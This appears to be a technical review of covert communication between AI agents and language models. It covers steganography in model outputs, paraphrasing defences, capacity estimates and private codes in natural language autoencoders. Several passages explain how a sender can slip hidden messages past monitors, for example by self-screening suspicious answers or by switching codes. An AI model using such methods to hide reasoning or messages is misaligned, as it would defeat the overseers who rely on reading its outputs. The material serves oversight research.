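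| Method | Noise in training | Exact rounding in training | Comparing numbers (maximum 5) | Landmarks | Flipped bits (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | No | Yes | 4.97 | −32.2 | 5.14 |
| Discretise/regularise | Yes | No | 4.60 | −22.3 | 9.90 |
| Discretise/regularise, rounded | Yes | Yes | 4.67 | −30.0 | 9.91 |
| Gumbel-softmax | Yes | No | 4.59 | −21.5 | 9.89 |
| Gumbel-softmax, rounded | Yes | Yes | 4.76 | −24.2 | 9.84 |

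Noise hurt performance in the first game, mostly by slowing training. The straight-through method came close to the maximum score after 5,000 rounds of training. The other methods only began to improve after 15,000 rounds and needed more than 60,000 to reach their best scores. During this delay, the senders were learning to produce outputs large enough to overcome the noise. The average size of their outputs rose to about 1.8 or more, while with the straight-through method it stayed below 0.5. Scores and output sizes began to rise at about the same time.

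In the landmark game, the noisy methods did better. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise made the speaker try more messages, which helped it find a good code.

### Redundancy learned under noise

The game with flipped bits shows adaptation most clearly. The agents had three bits for a message that needed only one. Half the time, one of the three bits was flipped, which by Shannon's measure leaves a capacity of about 1.2 bits per message. Agents trained with each of the four methods that use noise learned to send one bit despite the flips. With the discretise/regularise unit, they chose codes in which a message for 0 and a message for 1 could never arrive as the same three bits. Sending 000 for one number and 111 for the other would meet this condition. The straight-through method scored 5.14, about what guessing would give, and its agents sent the same message for both numbers.

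Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, found redundancy in a much larger game. A speaker saw a photograph and described it in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and a listener had to pick the photograph out of a set of candidates. In the noisy version, each symbol had a fixed probability of being replaced by a blank. The speaker found out whether the listener had chosen correctly, but not which symbols had been blanked.

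The table gives the listener's accuracy with 4,096 candidates. The agents in the two right-hand columns trained with half the symbols blanked on average.

| Candidates in training | Trained without noise: tested clean | Trained without noise: tested with half blanked | Trained with noise: tested clean | Trained with noise: tested with half blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39% | 1% | 27% | 14% |
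| 64 | 79% | 5% | 67% | 33% |
| 256 | 94% | 6% | 91% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 97% | 6% | 97% | 68% |

Blanking half the symbols almost closed the channel for agents that had not trained with this noise. Agents that had trained with it still reached up to 68% accuracy, and with exactly five symbols missing, they did about as well as the other agents did with one missing. When their training included enough candidates, they also lost no accuracy on a clean channel. A warden who tested blanking only on agents that had not trained with it would therefore overestimate how well it works.

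The capacity of this channel helps explain the pattern. Ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20 can carry 43 bits. Blanking half of the symbols leaves about 22 bits on average, more than the 12 needed to identify one of 4,096 candidates. Blanking three quarters leaves about 11 bits, and accuracy fell to between 30% and 40% even for agents trained with noise.

The agents learned to handle a specific kind of disturbance, and its strength in training made little difference. Training with a quarter, half or three quarters of the symbols blanked gave similar results at every test level. But when Vital and colleagues added random noise to the image features and left the messages intact, agents that had trained with blanks did no better than the others. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) similarly notes that agents learn redundancy against the noise they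 meet in training, and that no fixed amount of redundancy helps if the message leaves out what the receiver needs.

### Rounding long messages

Rounding limits how much information each value in a message can carry, so a longer message can make up for coarser rounding. In *Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2022), senders described objects, images or sentences in up to 100 values, each rounded to one of ten levels. The receiver had to find the right object among 10,000, the right image among 100, or the right sentence among 77. In a fourth game, it had to identify which of 77 kinds of request a bank customer's sentence contained.

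When each message was a single 100-value block, accuracy was 100% for objects, 96% for images, 95% for sentences and 92% for requests, about the same as with unrounded messages. It made almost no difference whether the rounding applied throughout training or only afterwards.

Rounding after training did serious damage in the digit game, but these agents did not need to put extra information into the fine digits. Their 100 values with ten levels each can carry 332 bits, and naming one of 10,000 objects takes only about 13. When Carmeli and colleagues reduced the capacity, the timing of the rounding began to matter. With 50 values per message, agents that had trained with rounding identified the objects almost perfectly even with only two levels per value, or 50 bits in total. Agents whose messages were rounded only after training needed more than four levels to do as well.

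The number of different messages a sender uses can overstate how much gets through, because distinct messages help only if the receiver has learned to tell them apart. In the object game, a Gumbel-softmax sender with several symbols per message used 948 different messages for 1,000 objects, but its receiver did poorly when there were many candidates.

### Noise that the receiver can subtract

In *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025), the sender adds a random number to its signal, rounds the result and sends it. The receiver subtracts the same number, which it gets from a synchronised random number generator, whereas a warden's noise has to be unpredictable to both sides. Suppose the signal is 2.3, the steps are 1 wide and the shared random number is 0.4. The sender gets 2.7, which lies in the step from 2 to 3. The receiver takes the middle of that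 step, 2.5, and subtracts 0.4 to get 2.1. The error is never more than half a step.

The noise is added so that training can trace errors back through the rounding. Such noise does not help a warden close a hidden channel if the agents can also read the generator that produces it. The rounding still limits how much information passes, and in this system a penalty on message length lowers that limit further.

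In a small test, a speaker told a listener which of six places on a grid was the goal. With a negligible penalty on communication, the agents used about 110 bits per episode. A moderate penalty cut this to 90 bits without reducing success, so it removed only surplus information. At the highest penalty, the agents used only a few bits and reached the goal 55% of the time, because the penalty had also removed information that the task needed.

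At a setting with perfect success, even an efficient code averaged 4.75 bits per message, although the choice of goal contained only 1.81 bits of information. Kapoor and colleagues attribute part of the excess to rare goals, because the speaker saw them too seldom to learn short messages for them. Messages for the rarest goal took about 16 bits, and those for the most common took 0.25. In larger tasks, such as simulated football, the method usually cut traffic at least tenfold compared with 32-bit numbers while matching or improving performance, so ordinary learned messages have a lot of unused capacity.

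### Narrow and noisy messages

*Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the variational autoencoder's combination of noise and a KL penalty to messages between agents, and sets a fixed minimum for the noise.

The researchers describe the width of the reference distribution as the control on capacity, which is true only because the noise has a minimum level. Without that minimum, a sender facing a narrower reference distribution could shrink its signal and its noise by the same factor, leaving both the penalty and the information transmitted unchanged.

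Simply giving agents fewer numbers per message made them lose more often in simulated StarCraft battles. With the noise and the penalty, they performed as well or better with 67–83% fewer numbers. The method worked much less well when the penalty was applied to a separate branch of the network whose output did not feed into the receivers' decisions, so it was important that the receivers acted on the noisy message itself. The reduction is in numbers per message, not bits, so we can't tell from this alone how much information the agents stopped sending.

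Farooq and Iqbal (2026) combine an information bottleneck with a codebook in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*. They report that this reduced traffic by 71.4% and that their agents performed 181.8% better than agents that could not communicate.

Compression can also change the signals agents send. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, applied the discrete cosine transform to ten-number messages and dropped part of the result. Performance fell as they dropped more, but the agents still learned. In one battle scenario with 40% compression, the message values spanned a smaller range than without compression, whereas noise had widened the range in the number-comparing game.

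### Unused capacity and other routes

Agents can communicate poorly even when the channel is wide enough. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) gave a hand-designed sender and a learned one two bits per decision. Two robot arms had to move a bar together, and only one agent could see which of four targets was correct. Over 25 runs, the average success was 94% with the designed code, 56% with the learned one and 49% with no messages. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

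The channel had enough capacity, but the agents had not learned to use it. When the learned sender started with a receiver that could already decode the designed code, success rose to 86%. Part of that gain may come from the motor skills and extra training these agents also inherited. Other learning methods did not close the gap. Learning messages by trial and error reached 69%, and the discretise/regularise unit with exact rounding reached 49%. A warden who saw such agents fail might think the channel was closed, even though a better-trained pair could still use it to send two bits per decision.

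The codes that did emerge were specific to each trained pair. In a task where an aerial observer guided a ground vehicle, partners trained together succeeded 98% of the time, but a sender and receiver from different training runs succeeded only 14% of the time. Relabelling the four symbols closed little of this gap. Chauhan and Bera also fitted a program to infer the goal from one sender's symbols. It was right 54% of the time for that sender and 27% for others, so a warden would need to fit a new program for each trained pair.

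In a third task, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles, and again only one could see the target. They succeeded 99.9% of the time without sending messages, because each could sense the other's direction through the object.

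## Tests with messages planted in language model text

When agents develop their own code, researchers have to work out what each message carries before they can tell what a disturbance removed. Planting a known message, as in the tests of image sanitisers, avoids this problem.

In these tests, a sender answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a receiver who knows the code tries to recover the string from the rewritten text. The string is random so that the receiver can't work it out from the question. A judge scores the answer before and after rewriting to measure how much the paraphrasing reduces its quality.

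### Roger and Greenblatt's test

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, used this design to estimate how much information a model could hide in its chain of thought from human readers. They thought models at the time were unlikely to hide any, so they wrote the senders and receivers as programs that could call a language model as often as needed. These programs could also use cryptographic functions and secrets agreed in advance, so Roger and Greenblatt expected them to hide information better than a model could on its own. If so, the amount of hidden information that survives from the programs is an upper limit on what would survive from a model.

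The researchers wanted a paraphraser weaker than the sender, because a model able to read the hidden message might also deliberately preserve it. In most tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Some codes hid the message by shifting the model's word probabilities. These codes required access to the probabilities, so Llama 2, a small open model, wrote the answers. Other codes put the message in a set phrase or an invented detail, or left the method of hiding it up to the model.

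The questions were 256 open-ended instructions and 254 mathematics problems. A plain paraphraser received only the answer and had to keep all the information in it. A question-aware paraphraser also received the question and kept only the relevant information, so it could drop odd details that the plain one would have repeated.

Before rewriting, some codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After rewriting, almost all carried fewer than 2 bits, and only the codes that damaged the answers most carried more than 1. In a 750-character answer, 2 bits is about 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which is consistent with the paper's headline figure of at most 3. That figure assumes question-aware paraphrasing and a penalty for abnormal answers.

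Llama 2's answers to the open-ended instructions contained 783 bits of randomness in 1,274 characters, or about 615 bits per kilobyte. A sender free to choose the whole text could in principle use all of that randomness for a hidden message. The three bits left after paraphrasing are about half a percent of what a kilobyte of such text could hold.

### What rewriting costs

GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and the score was the share of answers it rated above the reference. On open-ended instructions, paraphrasing lowered the score of answers without hidden messages by 8%. On mathematics, it lowered the score by much less than the difference between GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's scores.

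A paraphraser that sees the question could have achieved this by ignoring GPT-4's text and answering the question itself. Roger and Greenblatt tested for this on the mathematics problems by having GPT-3.5 write new reasoning from scratch, with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The paraphrases scored higher than this new reasoning and several other substitutes, and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage.

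The judge scored the mathematics answers only on how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct. One of the paper's sample answers, about drawing a king and then a heart, multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The paraphraser corrected the multiplication and gave 1/208. Neither answer is right, but the paraphraser changed the text's conclusion when it was supposed to keep the information the same.

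At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's answers added 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt expected little loss of quality in fields such as programming, medicine and law, where an answer's value lies mainly in its content, and a greater loss in poetry or editing, where the exact wording matters.

A warden could avoid most of this downside by rewriting only suspicious answers. But in the test by Dimgba and Williams mentioned earlier, nearly all the synonym messages got through when a cautious detector selected which answers to rewrite. The test used 104 answers that each hid a message of one to four bits in synonyms, and 104 matching answers with no message.

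| Which answers the warden rewrites | Hidden messages stopped | Honest answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| All | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Those flagged by a sensitive detector | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Those flagged by a cautious detector | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

A better paraphraser would not have helped in the last row, because nearly all the messages reached the receiver in answers that were never paraphrased. The same cautious detector flagged about half the answers that carried a different, much denser code, so its overall success rate was a poor measure of how well it detected messages hidden in synonyms.

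### From recovered messages to bits

Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the receiver recovered the whole string. Suppose a string of n bits arrives intact a fraction f of the time, and a random wrong string arrives otherwise. The capacity per answer is then

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For long strings, this is almost exactly f × n − H(f), with the same H as in the binary formula. The first term is the average number of bits that arrive, and the second is the number lost because the receiver doesn't know which strings are intact. For a 30-bit message that the receiver recovers 5% of the time, the formula gives 1.5 − 0.29, or about 1.2 bits per answer.

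This average combines nineteen answers in twenty that deliver nothing with one that delivers all 30 bits. A sender can exploit this by hiding the same string in 100 answers. About five copies should arrive intact, and at least two do 96% of the time. Random 30-bit strings almost never match each other, so any string that appears twice is almost certainly the message. An ideal code would need only about 25 answers.

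Small capacities also add up over long texts. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 20-kilobyte text (about 3,000 words) can carry 60 bits, enough to spell out 12 random letters or pick one item from a list of a billion billion. A 128-bit encryption key would need about 43 kilobytes of text.

Roger and Greenblatt concluded that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would make hidden reasoning mostly useless, but that depends on how many bits the reasoning needs. In another of their experiments, they trained GPT-3.5 to hide one intermediate result, one of 18 possibilities, in its answer. Hiding the result took 4.2 bits and raised the share of answers that matched the user's political beliefs from 54% to 80%. At 3 bits per kilobyte, 1.4 kilobytes of text could carry that result.

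### When the estimate is too low

The formula counts any string with an error as carrying no information, so it can badly underestimate the capacity of a channel that damages messages only slightly. Suppose rewriting flips each of the 30 bits independently with probability 0.1. The whole string arrives intact only 4.2% of the time, and the formula gives 1.0 bit. The true capacity is 30 × (1 − H(0.1)), or 15.9 bits, which a sender could approach with an error-correcting code.

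Treating the bits as separate channels makes the opposite error, underestimating capacity, when messages arrive either whole or not at all. In the example with 5% recovery, each bit is right 52.5% of the time, which suggests a capacity of 0.05 bit per answer instead of 1.2. Roger and Greenblatt also tried this method and one that sorts the received strings by their number of wrong bits. The sorting method gave an estimate of 0.1 bit even for 256 purely random strings. They found that their results did not depend much on the method.

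A formula cannot correct for codes that nobody tested. Roger and Greenblatt left out codes that exploit the blind spots of one particular paraphraser, arguing that a defender could train the paraphraser after the sender's weights were fixed, though they did not train one themselves. Their figure would also be too low for a future model that found better ways to hide messages than they did.

### When the estimate is too high

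A common shortcut estimates leakage as 1 − H(a), where a is the receiver's accuracy on single bits. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* points out that this method reports leakage even from a closed channel. A receiver that guesses 1,000 bits at random will rarely get exactly 500 right, and getting either 516 or 484 right gives an estimate of 0.0007 bit per bit sent. Because 1 − H(a) is never negative, these errors don't cancel over repeated tests.

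For a test on N bits, the average false leakage is about 0.72/N per bit. This is negligible in a test on 1,000 bits, but in a test on 20 bits it is nearly 4% of the channel.

The paper's remedy is to compute mutual information from a table of what was sent and what the receiver reported, and then apply the Miller–Madow correction, which subtracts

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here r is the number of different values sent and c the number of different values received. For single bits, both are usually 2, and the correction is 0.72/N, which equals the average excess. If the receiver gives the same output every time, c is 1, and both the correction and the mutual information are zero. The paper could therefore report zero leakage for a receiver that was right 51.6% of the time. Negative results count as zero, so a receiver that guesses at random can still show slight leakage.

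The shortcut can also underestimate the mutual information when one bit value is misread more often than the other. A receiver that always recognises a 1 but guesses when it gets a 0 is right 75% of the time. The shortcut gives 0.19 bit, while the mutual information is 0.31 bit.

The correction assumes that the tested bits are independent, but bits from the same text usually aren't. In one of Dimgba and Williams's tests with randomised rewriting, the receiver never recovered a whole message sent in the denser code, but it returned 1,968 single bits, of which 54.2% were right. That many independent coin tosses would land that far from 50% less than once in 5,000 tries. But many of the bits came from the same answers, rewritten three times each, so there were fewer than 1,968 independent trials. Dimgba and Williams therefore drew no conclusion about leakage. They also did not treat the failure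 to recover whole messages as proof that nothing leaked, since another receiver might have recovered something.

### Six codes against two paraphrasers

Most of the codes in Roger and Greenblatt's test relied on wording or on details that a reader didn't need. Anwar and colleagues compared such codes with codes in the meaning of the text, using a single task. A model summarised a loan application and then, in a separate run, used only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. In their artificial data, the right decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which the summary was not allowed to mention. The applicant's finances indicated the right decision only about 70% of the time.

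They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to hide the nationality in the summary and to read it back. Each of the six codes hides one bit. Two use layout, two use wording or grammar, and two use the meaning of the summary. A copy of the model without this training rewrote the summary, following one of two sets of instructions. The light instructions, which Anwar and colleagues adapted from a test on models' reasoning, were to keep every detail and the structure. The heavy instructions were to disrupt every possible hidden channel, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, while preserving the meaning.

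The table shows how often the receiver made the right decision on 1,000 new summaries per code, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Where the bit is hidden | No rewriting | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout: headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Layout: lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording: choice of word | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording: grammar | 100% | 50% | 52% |
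| Meaning: topics covered | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning: slant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Light rewriting defeated only the grammar code. Heavy rewriting damaged all four surface codes but had little effect on the meaning codes, as the theory predicts for a paraphraser that keeps the meaning. In the summaries with a hidden slant, 83% of the pairs of neighbouring words were new after heavy rewriting, and the receiver still made no mistakes. For the code in the choice of topics, accuracy was 95%, so at least 0.71 of the one hidden bit got through.

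Accuracy below 50%, such as the 38% in the third row, also implies that information survived, because a receiver that reversed all its guesses would have been right 62% of the time. The receivers had learned their codes from the original summaries, so receivers trained on rewritten summaries might have done better on the surface codes too.

Anwar and colleagues planted these codes using explicit examples. Codes that arise on their own in training may be fainter and easier to disrupt. A model also has less choice about what to include in a mathematical solution than in a loan summary.

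### Damage to honest content

Heavy rewriting also changed facts. For each code, Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 summaries with their rewritten versions. The model rated the content as preserved in 97% of cases after light rewriting and 84% after heavy rewriting. For the word-choice code, heavy rewriting damaged 24% of the summaries.

Some of the errors were serious. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses, which overstated them twelvefold. Twelve years of employment became "a decade and a half". Exact sums became vague or disappeared, and some summaries contained new claims.

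To see whether these errors mattered, the researchers took 2,000 ordinary summaries with no hidden code and had a model that had never learned a code use them to accept or reject applications. Heavy rewriting reduced overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but this average largely hides a bigger drop, from 67% to 59%, on applications that deserved rejection. Accuracy on those that deserved acceptance rose from 71% to 74%. The vaguer summaries had lost details such as high expenses, which would have counted against the applicant, so a lender using them would have approved more bad loans.

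### The steganographic gap

If a receiver does worse after a text is paraphrased, the paraphraser may have removed the code or damaged the ordinary content. The steganographic gap helps to distinguish the two. It measures how much more the text helps a reader who knows the code than an equally able reader who does not. Damage to the ordinary content should harm both readers, while losing the code harms only the reader who relied on it.

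For the loan task, Anwar and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 1,500 ordinary summaries. This outsider was correct on about 68% of new summaries, close to the 70% maximum achievable from the finances alone. A perfect code should therefore produce a gap of about 30 percentage points between the intended reader and the outsider.

| Where the bit is hidden | No rewriting | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting |
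|---|---|---|---|
| Layout: headings | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Layout: lists | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Wording: choice of word | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Wording: grammar | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Meaning: topics covered | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Meaning: slant | 28 | 29 | 30 |

Before rewriting, the gap revealed all six codes, including the two that paraphrasing could not remove. Rewriting changed the outsider's accuracy on each kind of summary by less than three points, so nearly all the change in the table comes from the receiver. The negative values arise because the receiver had learned to rely on the code and ignore the finances, so once the code was gone, it did worse than the outsider, which had never learned the code.

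The reliability of the gap depends on the comparison with the outsider. With the headings code, the outsider was right 48% of the time, because these summaries were longer and more hedged than the ones it had trained on. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, which reduces the gap to 35 points. Rewriting the summaries did not help with the code in the choice of topics, because some summaries discussed risks that the application never mentioned, which misled the outsider but not the receiver.

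Each gap also applies to only one question. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues encoded a model's reasoning in a simple letter cipher that leaves digits unchanged. The gap was close to zero when the readers had to find the answer, because the numbers were enough. It was large when they had to tell whether the text contained a remark about being tested. An auditor who measures the gap for the wrong question can therefore miss a hidden message.

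Information can still pass when the gap is zero, even for the right question. In another version of the loan task, a model learned to signal the decision through the tone of its summary. An untrained model and the trained one both read the decision from the tone correctly 88% of the time. The tone was therefore not a hidden code by this definition, although a person skimming the summaries might not have noticed it.

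The measure also requires the receiver to act on the information during the test and to do its best. A model that suspected an audit could shrink the gap by deliberately doing badly. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several outsiders and keeping their identities secret, because the receiver would have to match its performance to theirs to avoid standing out.

### Removing what ordinary paraphrasing leaves

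Other studies from 2026 also found that meaning codes survived ordinary paraphrasing. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) then tested a paraphraser that was told which feature of the text carried the message and asked to remove it. On science questions with three models, the receiver recovered 89% to 99% of the messages in full after ordinary paraphrasing, and 20% to 41% after this targeted rewriting. The messages were only four or five bits long, so guessing would have succeeded about one time in twenty. Targeted rewriting raised the share of wrong bits from at most 2.4% to between 27% and 37%, which leaves roughly 0.05 to 0.16 bit of information for each bit sent.

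Targeted rewriting requires the warden to suspect the right feature, and a sender with several codes can switch between them. Dimgba and Williams let a sender switch codes whenever a message failed. By the last of four rounds, the receiver recovered 12 of 48 messages, compared with 6 when the sender never switched. The difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and most of the gain came from senders that had started with the code that rewriting always destroyed.

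A warden can also make the hidden information public. Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser on texts that used code words to track a series of coin flips. They rewarded it for shrinking the steganographic gap and penalised it whenever the receiver's answer changed. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the information readable to the outsider, with almost no loss to the receiver. This suits a warden who wants to monitor a model's reasoning, but it would not help one who needs to keep the information from the receiver.

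Standard formats leave the sender fewer choices. If a record has ten fields that can appear in any order, the order can carry log₂(10!), or 21.8 bits. A program that always sorts the fields alphabetically removes all 21.8 bits without changing anything the reader needs. The program in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* does this kind of sorting by default because it is harmless. To avoid disturbing legitimate text, the default setting only reports suspicious spacing and synonyms without changing them. In tests with this setting, messages hidden in spacing or synonyms arrived complete, although the program flagged every one. The setting reduced capacity by an average of 60% across all channels, compared with 100% when the program also rewrote the text.

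Content is harder to standardise, because the warden has to find an alternative that works just as well. Roger and Greenblatt note that a weak paraphraser may be unable to produce another large prime number, or to tell whether two steps of a program are safe to swap. They suggest penalising the writer for making such choices freely. A judge could lower the score of an answer that uses an unusual example where a well-known one would do, or a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library.

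In a test of a simpler penalty, GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each answer looked. This ruled out the most blatant codes, which had been getting through because the receiver sometimes noticed a hidden message that the paraphraser had missed. If the receiver and the paraphraser each independently notice a fraction q of all n-bit messages, the capacity is about n × q × (1 − q) bits per answer. With 30-bit messages and q = 0.9, an average of 2.7 bits per answer still gets through.

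But a sender can run the same check and replace its suspicious answers with ordinary ones. A sender that did this still got an average of 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspicion and only a small loss of quality.

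## Tests on English descriptions of a model's internal state

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates the internal state of a language model into English and back. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers encode what the model has computed so far, but people can't read them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation vector in English, and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Anthropic used such descriptions to check Claude Opus 4.6 for unwanted behaviour before releasing it.

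An NLA is an autoencoder whose bottleneck is English text instead of numbers. The verbalizer sends descriptions to the reconstructor, and both are trained towards the same goal, like the agents that invent their own signals. Nobody plants a message in the descriptions, so any hidden encoding has to develop during training. If one developed, the reconstructor would extract different information from a description than auditors get by reading it.

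### Why the pair could develop a private code

Let h be an activation vector, z its description and AR(z) the vector that the reconstructor rebuilds. Training lowers the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

after scaling every vector to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

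The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. Training can't trace these errors back through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction and less likely if it led to a bad one.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. If the verbalizer happens to start its descriptions of legal texts with "The" slightly more often than its descriptions of recipes, training can strengthen this difference into a rule that no human reader knows, just as it strengthens the signals of agents that share a reward.

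The pair could also pass much more information if it abandoned English. A description has fewer than 500 tokens, or about two kilobytes. Roger and Greenblatt measured 615 bits per kilobyte for Llama 2's English, and at that rate a description could carry about 1,200 bits. If the verbalizer could use any sequence of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit would be about 8,300 bits.

### Keeping the descriptions in English

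Two measures help keep the verbalizer's output in ordinary language. The first is a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activation vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the summaries. After this stage, the pair typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

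The second measure is a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, which penalizes the verbalizer for moving its word probabilities far from those of a reference model. In this kind of training, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning began. A variational autoencoder also uses KL divergence, to keep its code close to a fixed distribution.

With both measures in place, reinforcement learning raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

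In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the variance explained went up. The reconstructor could apparently use text that made no sense to people, which is direct evidence that this kind of training can produce a private code.

### Paraphrasing the finished descriptions

To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions produced by trained NLAs and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Three of the changes, which were shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing, and translating into French, preserve meaning. They caused only small drops in the variance explained, and the drops did not grow as training went on. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of hidden messages.

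Two other changes caused large drops, which may have grown late in training. One made the description coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected these losses because both changes remove information. This is reasonable, but the test leaves open whether the reconstructor uses the text as a person would. A person gets little from a claim that the next paragraph contradicts, so a reconstructor that relies on such claims is using the text differently.

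A small drop in variance explained can still correspond to a fair number of bits. As a rough guide, suppose an activation vector behaved like 1,000 independent Gaussian values of equal variance. By Shannon's theory, an ideal code would need about 870 bits to explain 0.70 of the variance and about 820 bits to explain 0.68, so a drop of 0.02 would mean that paraphrasing had removed about 50 bits. Real activation vectors have most of their variance in fewer directions, so the true number is probably lower. Some of the drop may also occur because the reconstructor was never trained on the paraphraser's style, rather than because paraphrasing removed a code.

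Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on the NLA that Fraser-Taliente's team released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another model rewrote the descriptions of 60 activation vectors, and Denamganaï measured how much the direction of each reconstructed vector changed, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as using the description of an unrelated activation.

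The median paraphrase caused damage of 0.021. About 5% of the paraphrases caused damage of more than 0.25, although a judge had accepted them as preserving the meaning, and nothing in the text distinguished them from the rest. Replacing the same number of words with the verbalizer's own second choices caused 0.073 less damage than paraphrasing (p = 0.041), so the reconstructor worked slightly better with the verbalizer's vocabulary.

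Shuffling all the words of a description caused damage of 0.152. Denamganaï concludes that any conventions the pair shares are mostly in word order. But word order also carries meaning in ordinary English ("the bank sued the customer" differs from "the customer sued the bank"), so this result is weak evidence of private conventions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimization pressure would probably turn the descriptions into hidden messages eventually, although they haven't seen this happen with the warm start. The writing already got steadily worse during training.

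### A code that paraphrasing leaves intact

Suppose a verbalizer swaps "Paris" and "Rome" when it describes activation vectors. If the reconstructor swaps them back, it rebuilds every vector as well as it would from correct descriptions, but an auditor who reads the swapped descriptions gets the wrong city each time.

Denamganaï proves this in general. Let σ be any consistent relabelling, a rule that replaces each possible text with a different one so that no two texts become the same, and let σ⁻¹ be the rule that undoes it. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer (AV) writes, and σ⁻¹ to everything the reconstructor (AR) reads. The combined system is then

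(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where ∘ means that the step on the right happens first. The two relabellings cancel, so every score that depends only on the vector going in and the vector coming out stays the same. The accuracy of an auditor who takes the words at face value can change completely. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that people can understand the descriptions.

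The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes. The warm start and the KL penalty both favour ordinary usage, and a random relabelling would incur a high KL penalty because it would turn the descriptions into gibberish. Both probably protect much less against swaps between equally plausible words, such as one city for another.

Paraphrasing doesn't reveal such a swap either, because the swap is a meaning code and paraphrasing preserves meaning. The reconstructor decodes "a travel guide for Rome" as Paris, just as it did "a guide to Rome". The small losses under paraphrasing therefore show only that the pair makes little use of surface codes.

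### Reading the descriptions with a different reconstructor

A private code should be useless to a reconstructor that was never trained with the verbalizer. Denamganaï compared the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B by giving each reconstructor the descriptions from the other pair's verbalizer.

The test used 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account, such as a sentence about what the user had asked for, and up to eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. The reconstructor turned the description and every account into vectors, and ranked the accounts by how closely their vectors matched the description's. An easier version of the test replaced the altered accounts with true accounts of other conversations.

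In the table, 0% means the reader ranked the true account no better than when given a description of some other conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The last column gives the results after a model paraphrased the true account, so that it no longer shared exact wording with the rival accounts.

| Reader and what it read (Qwen) | Finding the right conversation | Rejecting false claims | Rejecting false claims, true account paraphrased |
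|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own reconstructor, description | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, description | 64% | 18% | 7% |
| Language model, description | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| Language model, conversation | 95% | 100% | 92% |

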